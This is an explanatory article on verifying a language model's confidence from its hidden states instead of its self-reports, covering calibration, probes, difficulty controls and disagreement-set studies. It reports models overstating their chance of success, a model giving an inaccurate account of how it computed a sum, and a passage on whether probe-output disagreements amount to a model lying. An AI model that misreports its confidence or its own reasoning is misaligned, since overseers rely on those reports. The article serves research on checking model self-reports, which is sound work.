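# Verifying a language model's internal confidence without relying on its self-reports

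## What confidence means in a language model, and why its own word is not enough

In research on large language models, confidence is an estimate of how likely a model's answer is to be right. The easiest way to get an estimate is to add "how sure are you, from 0 to 100?" to the question. The number the model writes in reply is its stated confidence, which many papers call verbal or verbalized confidence. But the model generates that number as text, the same way it generates the answer, and nothing in that process guarantees that the number depends on whatever made the answer right or wrong.

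Recent models still badly overestimate how likely they are to be right. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. On average, the model put its chance of resolving a problem at 0.617, but its actual rate was 0.103. The gap is smaller in ordinary question answering. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol stated its confidence as about 98 out of 100 and was right about 82% of the time, though the confidence Anthropic's Fable 5 stated was much closer to its accuracy. Researchers therefore look for evidence that doesn't depend on the model's self-reports by reading the network's internal states, altering them, and observing what the model does.

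### Inside the model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer updates every vector, partly by drawing in information from earlier tokens and never from later ones. The vector at one token and one layer is a hidden state, also called an activation. At the top of the stack the network converts the last token's hidden state into a score $z_i$ for each token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

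$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities when high and sharpens them when low. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again for the next one. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the answer's output probability. Papers often report its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

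Researchers train probes to find out what hidden states contain. A probe is a small classifier or regression that takes a hidden state and predicts some property, such as whether the model's answer is right. The researcher records hidden states from many answered questions, labels each answer right or wrong, fits the probe on some of these examples and tests it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain the information in a form that a simple formula can extract, though the network itself may not use it.

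Researchers have to intervene on the network to find out what it uses. In steering, they add a vector to the hidden states while the model runs and check whether the stated confidence changes. A common choice of vector is the average hidden state on high-confidence answers minus the average on low-confidence ones. Patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) first removed the information about the model's answer by overwriting the answer tokens with averages from other questions, then restored the original hidden state at a single token and layer. If the original confidence returns, that hidden state carried enough information to produce it. Ablation is the opposite test, substituting an uninformative average at one place and leaving the rest of the run intact. If the confidence report degrades,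 it depended on that place.

### Four things that are easy to run together

An answer's correctness, its output probability, the model's internal confidence signal and the confidence the model reports can each change while the others stay the same. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney", which is wrong. The answer's output probability, which measures how strongly the network favoured that string of tokens, might be 0.7. The hidden states may also contain an internal confidence signal, a pattern that evaluates the answer and would have been different had the answer been "Canberra". When the user asks how sure it is, the model may write "95%".

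Output probability is the measure people most often mistake for confidence. It measures how likely a particular wording is, and one correct answer can have many wordings. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which compete for the same probability although both are right. Length also lowers the probability of an answer. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give the whole answer a probability of about 0.35, no matter how settled the content is. Both problems largely go away when the model only has to pick a letter from a list of options, and output probability works well in that setting. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared methods on multiple-choice questions in seven languages and found that the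 network's own probabilities were the best calibrated and the confidence scores the models wrote were the worst.

Two studies found that a model's written confidence only loosely follows its output probability. *Confidence Under the Hood* (Kumar, Morabito and colleagues, 2024) reported an average rank correlation of 0.42 for GPT-4, the highest among the models it tested. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two measures in 30 publicly available models. They correlated at 0.48 when averaged over each combination of task, model and prompt, but the average correlation was only 0.135 across individual questions, which is where a user needs the number. This is partly because models trained to follow instructions score near the top of the scale on both measures, and such a narrow range limits the correlation.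 Zhang and colleagues also don't treat output probability as the standard for stated confidence, since it is often miscalibrated itself. The low correlation therefore shows that the two measures differ, but not which is the better guide.

### Calibration and discrimination

"Better guide" has two meanings here, and a measure can be good in one and useless in the other.

The first is calibration, the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. In the standard illustration, from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a calibrated classifier that makes 100 predictions at 0.8 gets 80 of them right. To reduce this to one number, researchers sort $n$ answers into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence and compute the expected calibration error, or ECE:

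$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

In each bin, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of right answers and $\mathrm{conf}$ is the average confidence. A score of zero is perfect. The score depends somewhat on how the answers are binned, so small differences between papers mean little. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers.

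Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) used models' own ratings of question difficulty to predict which questions they would get wrong. The AUROC was about 0.55 for most models, which is poor discrimination.

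A model can look perfectly calibrated even when its stated confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gives ten answers, five with a stated confidence of 0.9 and five with 0.6, and three in each group are right. The 0.6 group is perfectly calibrated. The 0.9 group is off by 0.3 and makes up half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.15. AUROC compares each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 6 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 6, and 12 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (6 + 6)/24 = 0.5. If the model instead states 0.6 for all ten answers, its confidence matches its accuracy and the ECE drops to zero, but AUROC is still 0.5.

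The reverse can also happen. If the model had stated 0.3 for the six right answers and 0.2 for the four wrong ones, its AUROC would be 1 and its ECE would be 0.5.

As with the ten answers, real training can improve calibration without improving discrimination. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibrated confidence. ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise, because the model mostly shifted its stated confidence among a few values it used often. Recalibration after the fact can also lower ECE. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), fitting a correction curve cut the ECE of stated confidence from between 0.16 and 0.27 to between 0.005 and 0.032. But the stated confidence discriminated poorly between right and wrong answers, with an AUROC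 of 0.53 to 0.60, and this kind of rescaling can't fix how the answers are ranked.

In the conjecture study, by contrast, Sol Ultra's average stated probability exceeded its success rate by almost exactly its ECE of 0.513. That can only happen if the model overstated its chances at practically every level of confidence. Its stated probabilities still carried some information, because they tended to be higher for the problems it went on to resolve.

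A low expected calibration error (ECE) is weak evidence of an internal confidence signal. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) lists ECEs from 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. That difference matters to users, but an outsider who knew only a model's overall accuracy could reach an ECE of zero by giving that accuracy as the confidence for every answer. Discrimination, which means assigning higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones, is harder to fake, but it can also arise without self-examination.

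### Accurate reports from the wrong source

A model can learn to state high confidence out of habit. Wang and colleagues sampled answers to mathematics questions from three models before any confidence training and found that fewer than 5% of the stated confidence values were below 0.5. Wrong answers got the same few high numbers as right ones. On a set of easy questions, this habit is accurate by luck. A model can also reread its answer as any other reader would and lower its stated confidence if it sees an arithmetic error. Or it can go by topic, giving a high number for European capitals and a low one for obscure sports records. Going by topic would produce a respectable AUROC on a mixed set of questions without using any information about how the model arrived at a particular answer.

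Psychologists found the same problem in people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position when giving reasons, and virtually all denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewer suggested it.

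A later experiment in the same article is more relevant to confidence because some of the reports were accurate. Participants read a long job application in which the researchers had varied five details, including whether the applicant had superb academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. They rated her, then said how much each detail had influenced each rating. For ratings of intelligence, their reports correlated at 0.94 with the real effects. The researchers also asked people who never saw the application how such details would influence them, and these outsiders' guesses correlated at 0.98. For ratings of how much they liked her, participants' reports correlated at −0.31 with the real effects, and the outsiders did about equally badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on common beliefs about how such details affect people's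 judgments, so the reports were accurate when those beliefs happened to be true.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that the studies don't show that people can never report accurately on their own processes. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) call the article's legacy mixed because it is among the most cited works in its field, but no research programme continued its work. Explaining a choice is also a different task from rating one's chance of being right. The use of a control group still applies to language models, because a model's report counts as evidence of self-observation only if it is more accurate than a guess by an outsider who has the same visible material.

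Language models give mistaken accounts of their own processing too. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the network estimates the sum while another works out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model describes the standard method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from human writing but learned to do arithmetic separately, without those explanations to guide it.

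### The 2022 starting point

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic shaped most later work on this question. They tested models of up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), starting with multiple-choice questions, on which the largest models' output probabilities were well calibrated. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration, so part of the models' success had come from comparing the listed options.

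They then sampled answers from the models, showed each answer back to the model that wrote it, and asked whether it was true or false. The probability the model gives to "true", called P(True), is a graded form of self-judgement. Answers that the 52-billion-parameter model scored above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Without worked examples in the prompt, however, the scores were poorly calibrated and close to 0.5. The paper also notes that the models had no explicit way to distinguish tokens they had written from tokens someone else had supplied. P(True) may therefore be the model's assessment of a piece of text, made the same way whoever wrote it.

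The other score, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is calculated before the model answers. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and trained the model, with an extra output attached, to predict from the question alone what share would be right. On new trivia questions, this reached an AUROC of 0.864. The version trained only on trivia also ranked arithmetic problems well, at 0.928, but reached only 0.606 on a story-completion task, where it gave low scores to everything. Helpful context also raised the score. When the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia article before a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the score rose from 18% to 78%.

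Kadavath and colleagues considered the objection that P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for anyone. They compared two models with the same design but different training data, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B averaged 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. The score therefore reflected something specific to each model, but the difference was only about 0.06. They also tested whether a predictor of a model's successes works better when it is trained starting from that model rather than from the other. It did for B (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846) but made no difference for A.

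*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) later tested this point and found that Qwen2.5-72B learned to predict Llama3-70B's correctness better than Llama learned to predict its own. When the researchers withheld the answers, the two models were about equally good at predicting either model's correctness. The 2022 results also come mostly from models trained only on raw text. Further training on human ratings damaged the calibration. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely restored it in the one quick experiment the team ran, but they warned that heavier training might do damage that no such adjustment could undo.

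### What a test has to settle

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on how models assess and control their own processing, found no agreed definition of this ability and no consensus on how to measure it. Much of the disagreement becomes easier to resolve once we split the claim that a model "knows how sure it is" into separate questions, each with its own kind of evidence.

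1. Is the signal present? A probe has to rank right answers above wrong ones on questions it has not seen.
2. Is it the model's own? If another model with the same text in view predicts the errors just as well, there is no sign of privileged access, meaning the use of information about itself that outsiders lack.
3. What does it stand for? A pattern that separates right answers from wrong ones might track the truth, the model's opinion of its answer, the familiarity of the topic, or a readiness to approve whatever answer is on the page.
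4. Does it cause the report? Altering the signal while leaving the question and answer alone has to move the stated number.
5. Does it guide action, for instance whether the model answers at all or declines?
6. Is it about the processing? A failing engine rattles, and the rattle varies with the fault. A warning light varies with the fault too, but its job in the car is to indicate it. A hidden state could be like either one.

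## Reading confidence from hidden states, and telling it apart from question difficulty

A probe can often predict from a model's hidden states whether the model's answer will be right, sometimes before the model starts writing it. But hidden states also encode information about the question, and some questions are hard for every model, so the probe may be detecting difficulty rather than the model's confidence. Much of the research on these probes is an attempt to separate the two.

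### Building a correctness probe

A correctness probe needs graded answers and the hidden states that go with them, usually for a few hundred to tens of thousands of questions. Researchers mostly run the model at temperature zero, so that a question always gets the same answer. To predict an answer in advance, they record the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ at the last token of the prompt, where the network has processed the whole question and written nothing. With $z=1$ for a right answer and $z=0$ for a wrong one, they then fit a logistic regression, which *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

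$$p(z = 1 \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b)$$

The vector $\mathbf{w}$ holds one weight for each number in the hidden state, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the sum into a probability. Fitting means choosing $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ so that right answers to the training questions get high probabilities and wrong ones get low probabilities. The researchers repeat this at other layers and compare the probes' AUROC on new questions.

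A hidden state has thousands of numbers, so a regression on a few hundred questions can fit noise. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) used 784 questions and hidden states of 2,048 numbers, so it compressed each state to 16 numbers before fitting. It derived the compression from the training questions only, which kept information about the test questions out of the probe.

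*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) describes two other mistakes in earlier work on the same model. One was splitting the data at random when several rows came from the same question, which put near-copies of test items into the training set. The other was grading solutions generated under too low a token limit. With a limit of 224 new tokens per answer, 60.6% of the model's solutions to school mathematics problems were graded as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the solutions that contained a readable answer were correct. A probe trained on the labels from the 224-token run would partly have been predicting which solutions run long.

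### Probes that read only the question

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested whether the hidden state at the end of a question predicts the answer's correctness in six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used something even simpler than logistic regression. They averaged the hidden states for questions the model got right, $\mu_{\text{true}}$, and for those it got wrong, $\mu_{\text{false}}$, and took the difference $\mathbf{w} = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$ as a "correctness direction". A new question's score is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint $\mu$ of the two averages:

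$$\text{score}(\mathbf{h}) = \frac{(\mathbf{h} - \mu)^{\top}\mathbf{w}}{\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert}$$

They found the direction using TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and applied it without refitting to five other datasets. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the questions alone, without using the language model's hidden states. A separate OpenAI embedding model turned each question into a vector summarising its meaning, and the classifier took that vector as input. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

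| Test questions | Hidden-state direction | Question-text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (held-out questions) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic ("What is 5 plus 2?") | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

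About 160 questions were enough to find a direction that gave robust results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full 48,540. The direction usually outperformed the models' stated confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.64 on TriviaQA. An exception was the 70-billion-parameter Llama on simple arithmetic, where stated confidence reached 0.913 and the direction 0.835. Some models wrote "I don't know" although the prompt asked for an answer. Those questions had the lowest scores, below questions the models answered incorrectly.

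The direction learned from trivia questions didn't transfer to GSM8K in any of the six models, even when more trivia questions were used in training. It did work on simple sums, so arithmetic itself can't be the obstacle. One possible explanation is that a model retrieves a fact, or fails to, while it processes the question, whereas a calculation with several steps can still go wrong later. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that recall and reasoning may rely on different internal checks. They also found that directions fitted separately on the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to each other, so some of them probably captured cues specific to one dataset.

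On TriviaQA, the question-text classifier outperformed the hidden-state direction for five of the six models, and a decision-tree version of the classifier did so for all six. But on unfamiliar kinds of question, the hidden-state direction did better in 23 of 24 comparisons, excluding GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain a signal of the model's own competence that the question's wording lacks.

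This comparison doesn't isolate the hidden states, though, because the two predictors use different classifiers as well as different inputs. A difference between two averages is less able to fit quirks of TriviaQA than a regression on 3,072 numbers, and might transfer better for that reason alone. A signal that transfers widely can also reflect the question rather than the model's confidence. Models get famous things right more often, so a direction that tracked fame would transfer from trivia to questions about cities and birth years. When Mistral 7B gave birth years, the correct answers with the highest scores were those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein.

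### Hard for this model, or hard for everyone

Suppose half the questions in a test are about famous people like Einstein and half are about obscure wrestlers, and every model gets the first half right and the second half wrong. A probe that detects fame would then predict correctness with an AUROC of 1. It would do just as well on the hidden states of a network that processed the questions without answering them, so its score isn't evidence of how this particular model arrives at its answers.

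Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, describe the problem by dividing a hidden state into two parts:

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{z}_{\text{public}} \oplus \mathbf{z}_{\text{private}}$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that the hidden state combines a public part and a private part. The public part holds features of the question that any model could extract, such as its topic and the names in it. The private part holds states specific to this model, such as whether it retrieved the fact. A probe fitted to correctness labels will use anything in either part that helps predict correctness.

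The best-known control for probes addresses a different problem. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) were concerned that a flexible probe might learn a task by itself, using the hidden states only to identify each word. They trained probes to label words by part of speech, then trained the same kind of probe on labels assigned at random to each distinct word. The hidden states can't contain a rule for random labels, so the probe has to memorise them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on the real task was much weaker evidence about what the hidden states contain. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other.

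*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. Under that assumption, its proposed method would be the least selective of those compared, because it scored 74.48% on random word labels, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite.

Even a perfect control task of this kind wouldn't rule out difficulty as an explanation for a probe's success. Shuffling the labels at random breaks their link to difficulty as well as to the model's own processing, so a probe that reads only difficulty fails on the shuffled labels and appears highly selective. Shuffling labels within groups that share the suspected confound is more informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will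 succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. To control for this, the labels were shuffled only among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels still beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. Researchers could control for difficulty in the same way, by shuffling labels among questions that equal numbers of other models get right.

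### How much the question gives away

A more direct approach is to predict a model's errors from the question alone and see how much the hidden states add. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, found several ways for a probe to score well on common datasets without any information about the model. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a probe can score well just by recognising the topic. Yes-or-no questions are easier to get right by luck. Some questions also have several right answers but only one in the answer key. For example, the answer key for ParaRel, a set of factual questions, lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field of work, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A probe can learn that answers to "field of work" questions are usually marked wrong.

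To estimate the combined effect of such shortcuts, Seo and colleagues gave each question to sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters. It can represent a question's topic and form but has little factual knowledge, and no access to the model whose errors it has to predict. They trained a classifier on its output to predict when Llama-3-8B would be right, and called the resulting score the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE. What remains after subtracting it from the probe's score is their estimate of the model's awareness of itself:

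$$\text{self-awareness} \approx \text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{text encoder}}$$

On ParaRel the probe had an AUROC of 0.888 and the tiny encoder 0.826, so self-awareness could account for at most 0.062 of the probe's score. Testing on topics absent from training removed the topic shortcut. The probe then fell to 0.703 and the encoder to 0.576, but the difference between them doubled to 0.128. On a set of open-ended requests for explanations, the same change cut the difference from 0.153 to 0.067.

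The subtraction assumes that the two kinds of information make additive contributions to AUROC. But AUROC can't exceed 1, so private information has less room to raise the score when the question alone already produces a high one. The small encoder also misses some public information. It may detect that a question is about a wrestler but not how well known the wrestler is, and the method then counts the wrestler's fame as the model's self-awareness.

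Kazei's baseline used simple text features, including the question's words, length and topic. The strictest version added a label for expected difficulty. The question set deliberately includes obscure facts from before the models' training data ends. Many datasets instead mix easy older facts with recent events, so a probe can do well just by detecting the year in the question.

For Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden states predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points better than the best baseline, which was within the noise. On the obscure questions they did 2.5 points worse. Llama 3.2 3B's hidden states beat the baselines by 21 to 25 points on two standard trivia sets, and about 81% of the probe's advantage over always guessing the more common outcome remained when the probe was transferred between datasets. Kazei points out that Llama 3's training included a stage that taught it to decline questions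 it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and that the published reports on the other two models tested describe nothing similar. The study doesn't test whether that stage caused the difference, but a result for one model can't be assumed to hold for another.

Output probability is another baseline a probe should beat, because it requires no extra computation. Seo and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to answer in one word and looked at the probabilities of its first token. On ParaRel questions from new topics, these probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.731, against 0.703 for the probe on the full hidden state. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a probe on Qwen2.5-Coder reached an AUROC of 0.677 when predicting whether the model's programs would be correct, while the program's log-probability reached 0.703. A probe that only matches output probability may still be detecting a real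 signal, but it hasn't found anything that the model's outputs don't already show.

### Another language model as the control

A second large language model is a tougher control than a small encoder because it can also recognise obscure names. As described earlier, *Generalized Correctness Models* found that, without seeing the answers, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B were about equally good at predicting which questions Llama would get right. In that study, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned whole language models instead of using probes, and they took their questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

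Their headline accuracies for predicting whether Llama answers correctly are 78.2% for Qwen and 77.6% for Llama itself. Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always guessing "right" would do about as well. AUROC is more informative because always guessing "right" scores only 0.5. Qwen's AUROC for predicting Llama was 0.753 and Llama's was 0.747, so Qwen again did about as well as Llama itself. When the target was Qwen, Qwen scored 0.763 and Llama scored 0.732. Qwen was therefore slightly better at predicting both models, as one would expect of a stronger model, though its lead was larger when predicting itself.

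Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern without any training. They had five models each predict whether the answers of all five were correct, and Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for every model, with AUROCs from 0.794 to 0.844. They also trained Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models. It then predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 when it trained only on its own graded answers. Some of the gain may come from having about eight times as many training examples. Still, training on other models' graded answers helped, which is hard to explain if the prediction depends mainly on introspection.

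### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues argue that comparisons like these can hide private information because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. They tested three models of similar size (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) on three factual recall datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematics datasets (MATH and GSM1K).

For each target model, they trained two kinds of probe to predict whether its answer would be right. A self-probe uses the target's own hidden states at the end of the question. An external probe uses another model's hidden states on the same question, but is also trained to predict whether the target answers correctly. They call the self-probe's advantage over the best external probe the premium gap. They used logistic regression at every fifth layer and averaged the AUROC over layers. Adding a hidden layer to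 the probes gave similar results.

There was no consistent gap on the full test sets. Gemma's self-probes had a small advantage on factual questions, but Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best external source for predicting the other two models. This suggests that Gemma represents questions well in general, not that it has special information about itself.

The models agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, meaning that both were right or both were wrong. To see why this matters, take a probe on Llama's hidden states that predicts Llama's correctness perfectly and contains nothing specific to Gemma. If the two models agree on 80% of questions, using it to predict Gemma gives

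$$0.8 \times 100\% + 0.2 \times 0\% = 80\%$$

The probe is right about Gemma exactly when Gemma and Llama agree. Its 80% accuracy therefore comes entirely from the overlap between the two models, with Llama's private information serving as a stand-in for Gemma's. This accuracy is not good evidence that an outsider can predict Gemma.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. This left about 1,600 to 2,300 of the 10,000 TriviaQA questions, depending on the pair, but only 142 to 216 of the 1,000 in GSM1K. They still trained the probes on the full set, because Gemma is right on the disagreements exactly when Llama is wrong. An external probe trained only on those questions could predict Gemma's success by detecting Llama's and reversing the prediction, without any information from Gemma.

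For factual questions, the self-probe now beat the external probes in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and every difference was statistically significant. In mathematics, the two kinds of probe performed about equally on MATH, and the external probes did better at most layers on GSM1K.

The paper puts the factual gap at about 5%, which is easy to misread as five points of AUROC. It is the share of the distance from the best external probe to a perfect score that the self-probe covers:

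$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{self}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{external}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{external}}}$$

A supplementary analysis, which added the larger Qwen3-32B as another external source, gives both the raw differences and these percentages. Seven of the nine differences remained significant. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the raw difference is 0.034 and the percentage is 6.8%. Dividing the difference by the percentage gives an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance, for the external probe, and therefore about 0.53 for the self-probe. The same calculation for all nine combinations puts the self-probes between about 0.50 and 0.57, compared with AUROCs of around 0.75 on the full factual test sets. The private signal is therefore detectable but too weak to be much use for deciding which answers to trust.

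The gap was near zero in early layers and became reliably positive between about a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network. Ashuach and colleagues take this as a sign that the gap comes from the model retrieving facts from memory, which other research places in the middle layers. They also replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns and trained probes on the resulting hidden states. On the three factual datasets, these probes recovered 54% to 75% of the original probes' performance above chance. Familiar names and topics therefore account for much of a question-only probe's performance on those datasets. On GSM1K, where difficulty depends on how the calculation is set up, the name-and-noun probes performed no better than chance.

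### Whether the disagreement set is a fair sample

Questions on which two models disagree are unusual, and they probably lie near the limit of what both models know. Ashuach and colleagues consider whether this alone could produce the gap between the two kinds of probe. They argue that harder questions should hurt both kinds equally, but the external probes' performance fell more.

That reply addresses difficulty but not how the set was selected. The set contains only questions on which the target and the other model had opposite results. If the other model's hidden states contain information about its own success, that information predicts the opposite of the target's result, which makes the external probe perform worse than it would with public information alone. The self-probe doesn't have this problem. The gap between the probes therefore combines how much the target's hidden states reveal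 about the target with how much the other model's hidden states mislead the external probe.

This bias can exaggerate the gap but can't easily create one, because it only arises if hidden states contain information tied to one model's own success, which is the point in dispute. The bias also looks modest here, since the external probes scored close to chance, not far below it. The finding that private information exists is therefore more reliable than the estimate of its size.

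Grading errors are harder to dismiss. The study marked a factual answer as right if one of the accepted names appeared in the model's text. This rule can mark one model right and the other wrong when both give the same answer in different words, which puts the question in the disagreement set. If the grader mislabelled 2% of each model's answers, these errors could make up about a sixth of a disagreement set containing 20% of the questions. A self-probe might then get its advantage from detecting how the model will phrase its answer. Regrading the disagreement set by meaning would test this.

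The models' different strengths don't explain the gap so easily. If Gemma is strong on film, for example, both kinds of probe can learn that, because both train on Gemma's results and can detect that a question is about film.

### Holding the question fixed

Researchers can also control for question difficulty by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question from the same model. A question-only probe gives both answers the same score, because the hidden state before the first answer token is identical for every answer the model might sample. Researchers therefore have to read the hidden states after the answers have started to diverge.

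Kirin did this with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. The probe used hidden states from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles, and only included attempts that hadn't yet stated an answer. Its AUROC for predicting correctness across different questions was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probability of the tokens written so far. But on a second set of 1,164 questions, token probability combined with simple facts about the question predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did.

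When one of two attempts at the same question was right and the other wrong, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. Difficulty can't explain this, since it was the same for both attempts. But the figure comes from only 73 pairs, so it is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way, and Kirin's tests on GSM8K and on another version of the model were inconclusive.

A probe that reads the hidden state later may also be detecting only what the visible text shows, because the first 48 tokens may already reveal that an attempt is going wrong. Kirin trained a language model on those tokens alone, and it distinguished right attempts from wrong ones about as well as the probe did. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reads the hidden state just after an answer and controls for both question difficulty and visible text. To control for difficulty, it samples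 20 answers to each question to measure how often the model gets that question right, then checks whether the hidden state predicts anything beyond that rate. To control for the text, it compares its probes with a classifier that uses only the words and lengths of the question and answer.

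## Whether a probe reads correctness or the model's opinion of its answer

Even after controlling for question difficulty and visible text, researchers may not know whether a probe detects correctness or the model's opinion of its answer, because models tend to endorse their right answers more often than their wrong ones. Suppose a model's yes-or-no verdict on its own answers matches the answer key 90% of the time. A probe that detects only the verdict would then predict correctness with 90% accuracy. The verdict and the answer key agree on most ordinary test questions, so researchers need to test the probe on answers where the two disagree.

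### Disagreements between probes and outputs

Researchers first became interested in probes as a second source of evidence that might be right when a model's output was wrong. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared probes with outputs in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both small and old by current standards. In their opening example, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while a linear probe on its hidden states favours "no". Some earlier researchers had likened such cases to lying, because they thought the model represented the truth internally but output something else.

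Liu and colleagues found little support for that view. They counted a disagreement as "deception" if the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong, and made no claim about intent. Such cases were rare on two of their three datasets. The third, a set of true and false factual claims, had a significant number, but the probe also made many errors on it. Most disagreements arose when the probe or the output was nearly undecided, and much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration on those uncertain answers. The probe also had the advantage of training on labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two datasets and lost by 1.7 on the third.

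On science exam questions, GPT-J's outputs were 84.1% accurate and the probe 88.6%, but a weighted average of their probabilities reached 90.5%, which shows that their errors are partly independent. The probe could still reflect the model's opinion of its answer, because a probe can disagree with the probability of an answer and still match the verdict the model would give on it. The researchers didn't test this, since they never asked the model to judge an answer after giving it.

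### Answers on which the model and the answer key conflict

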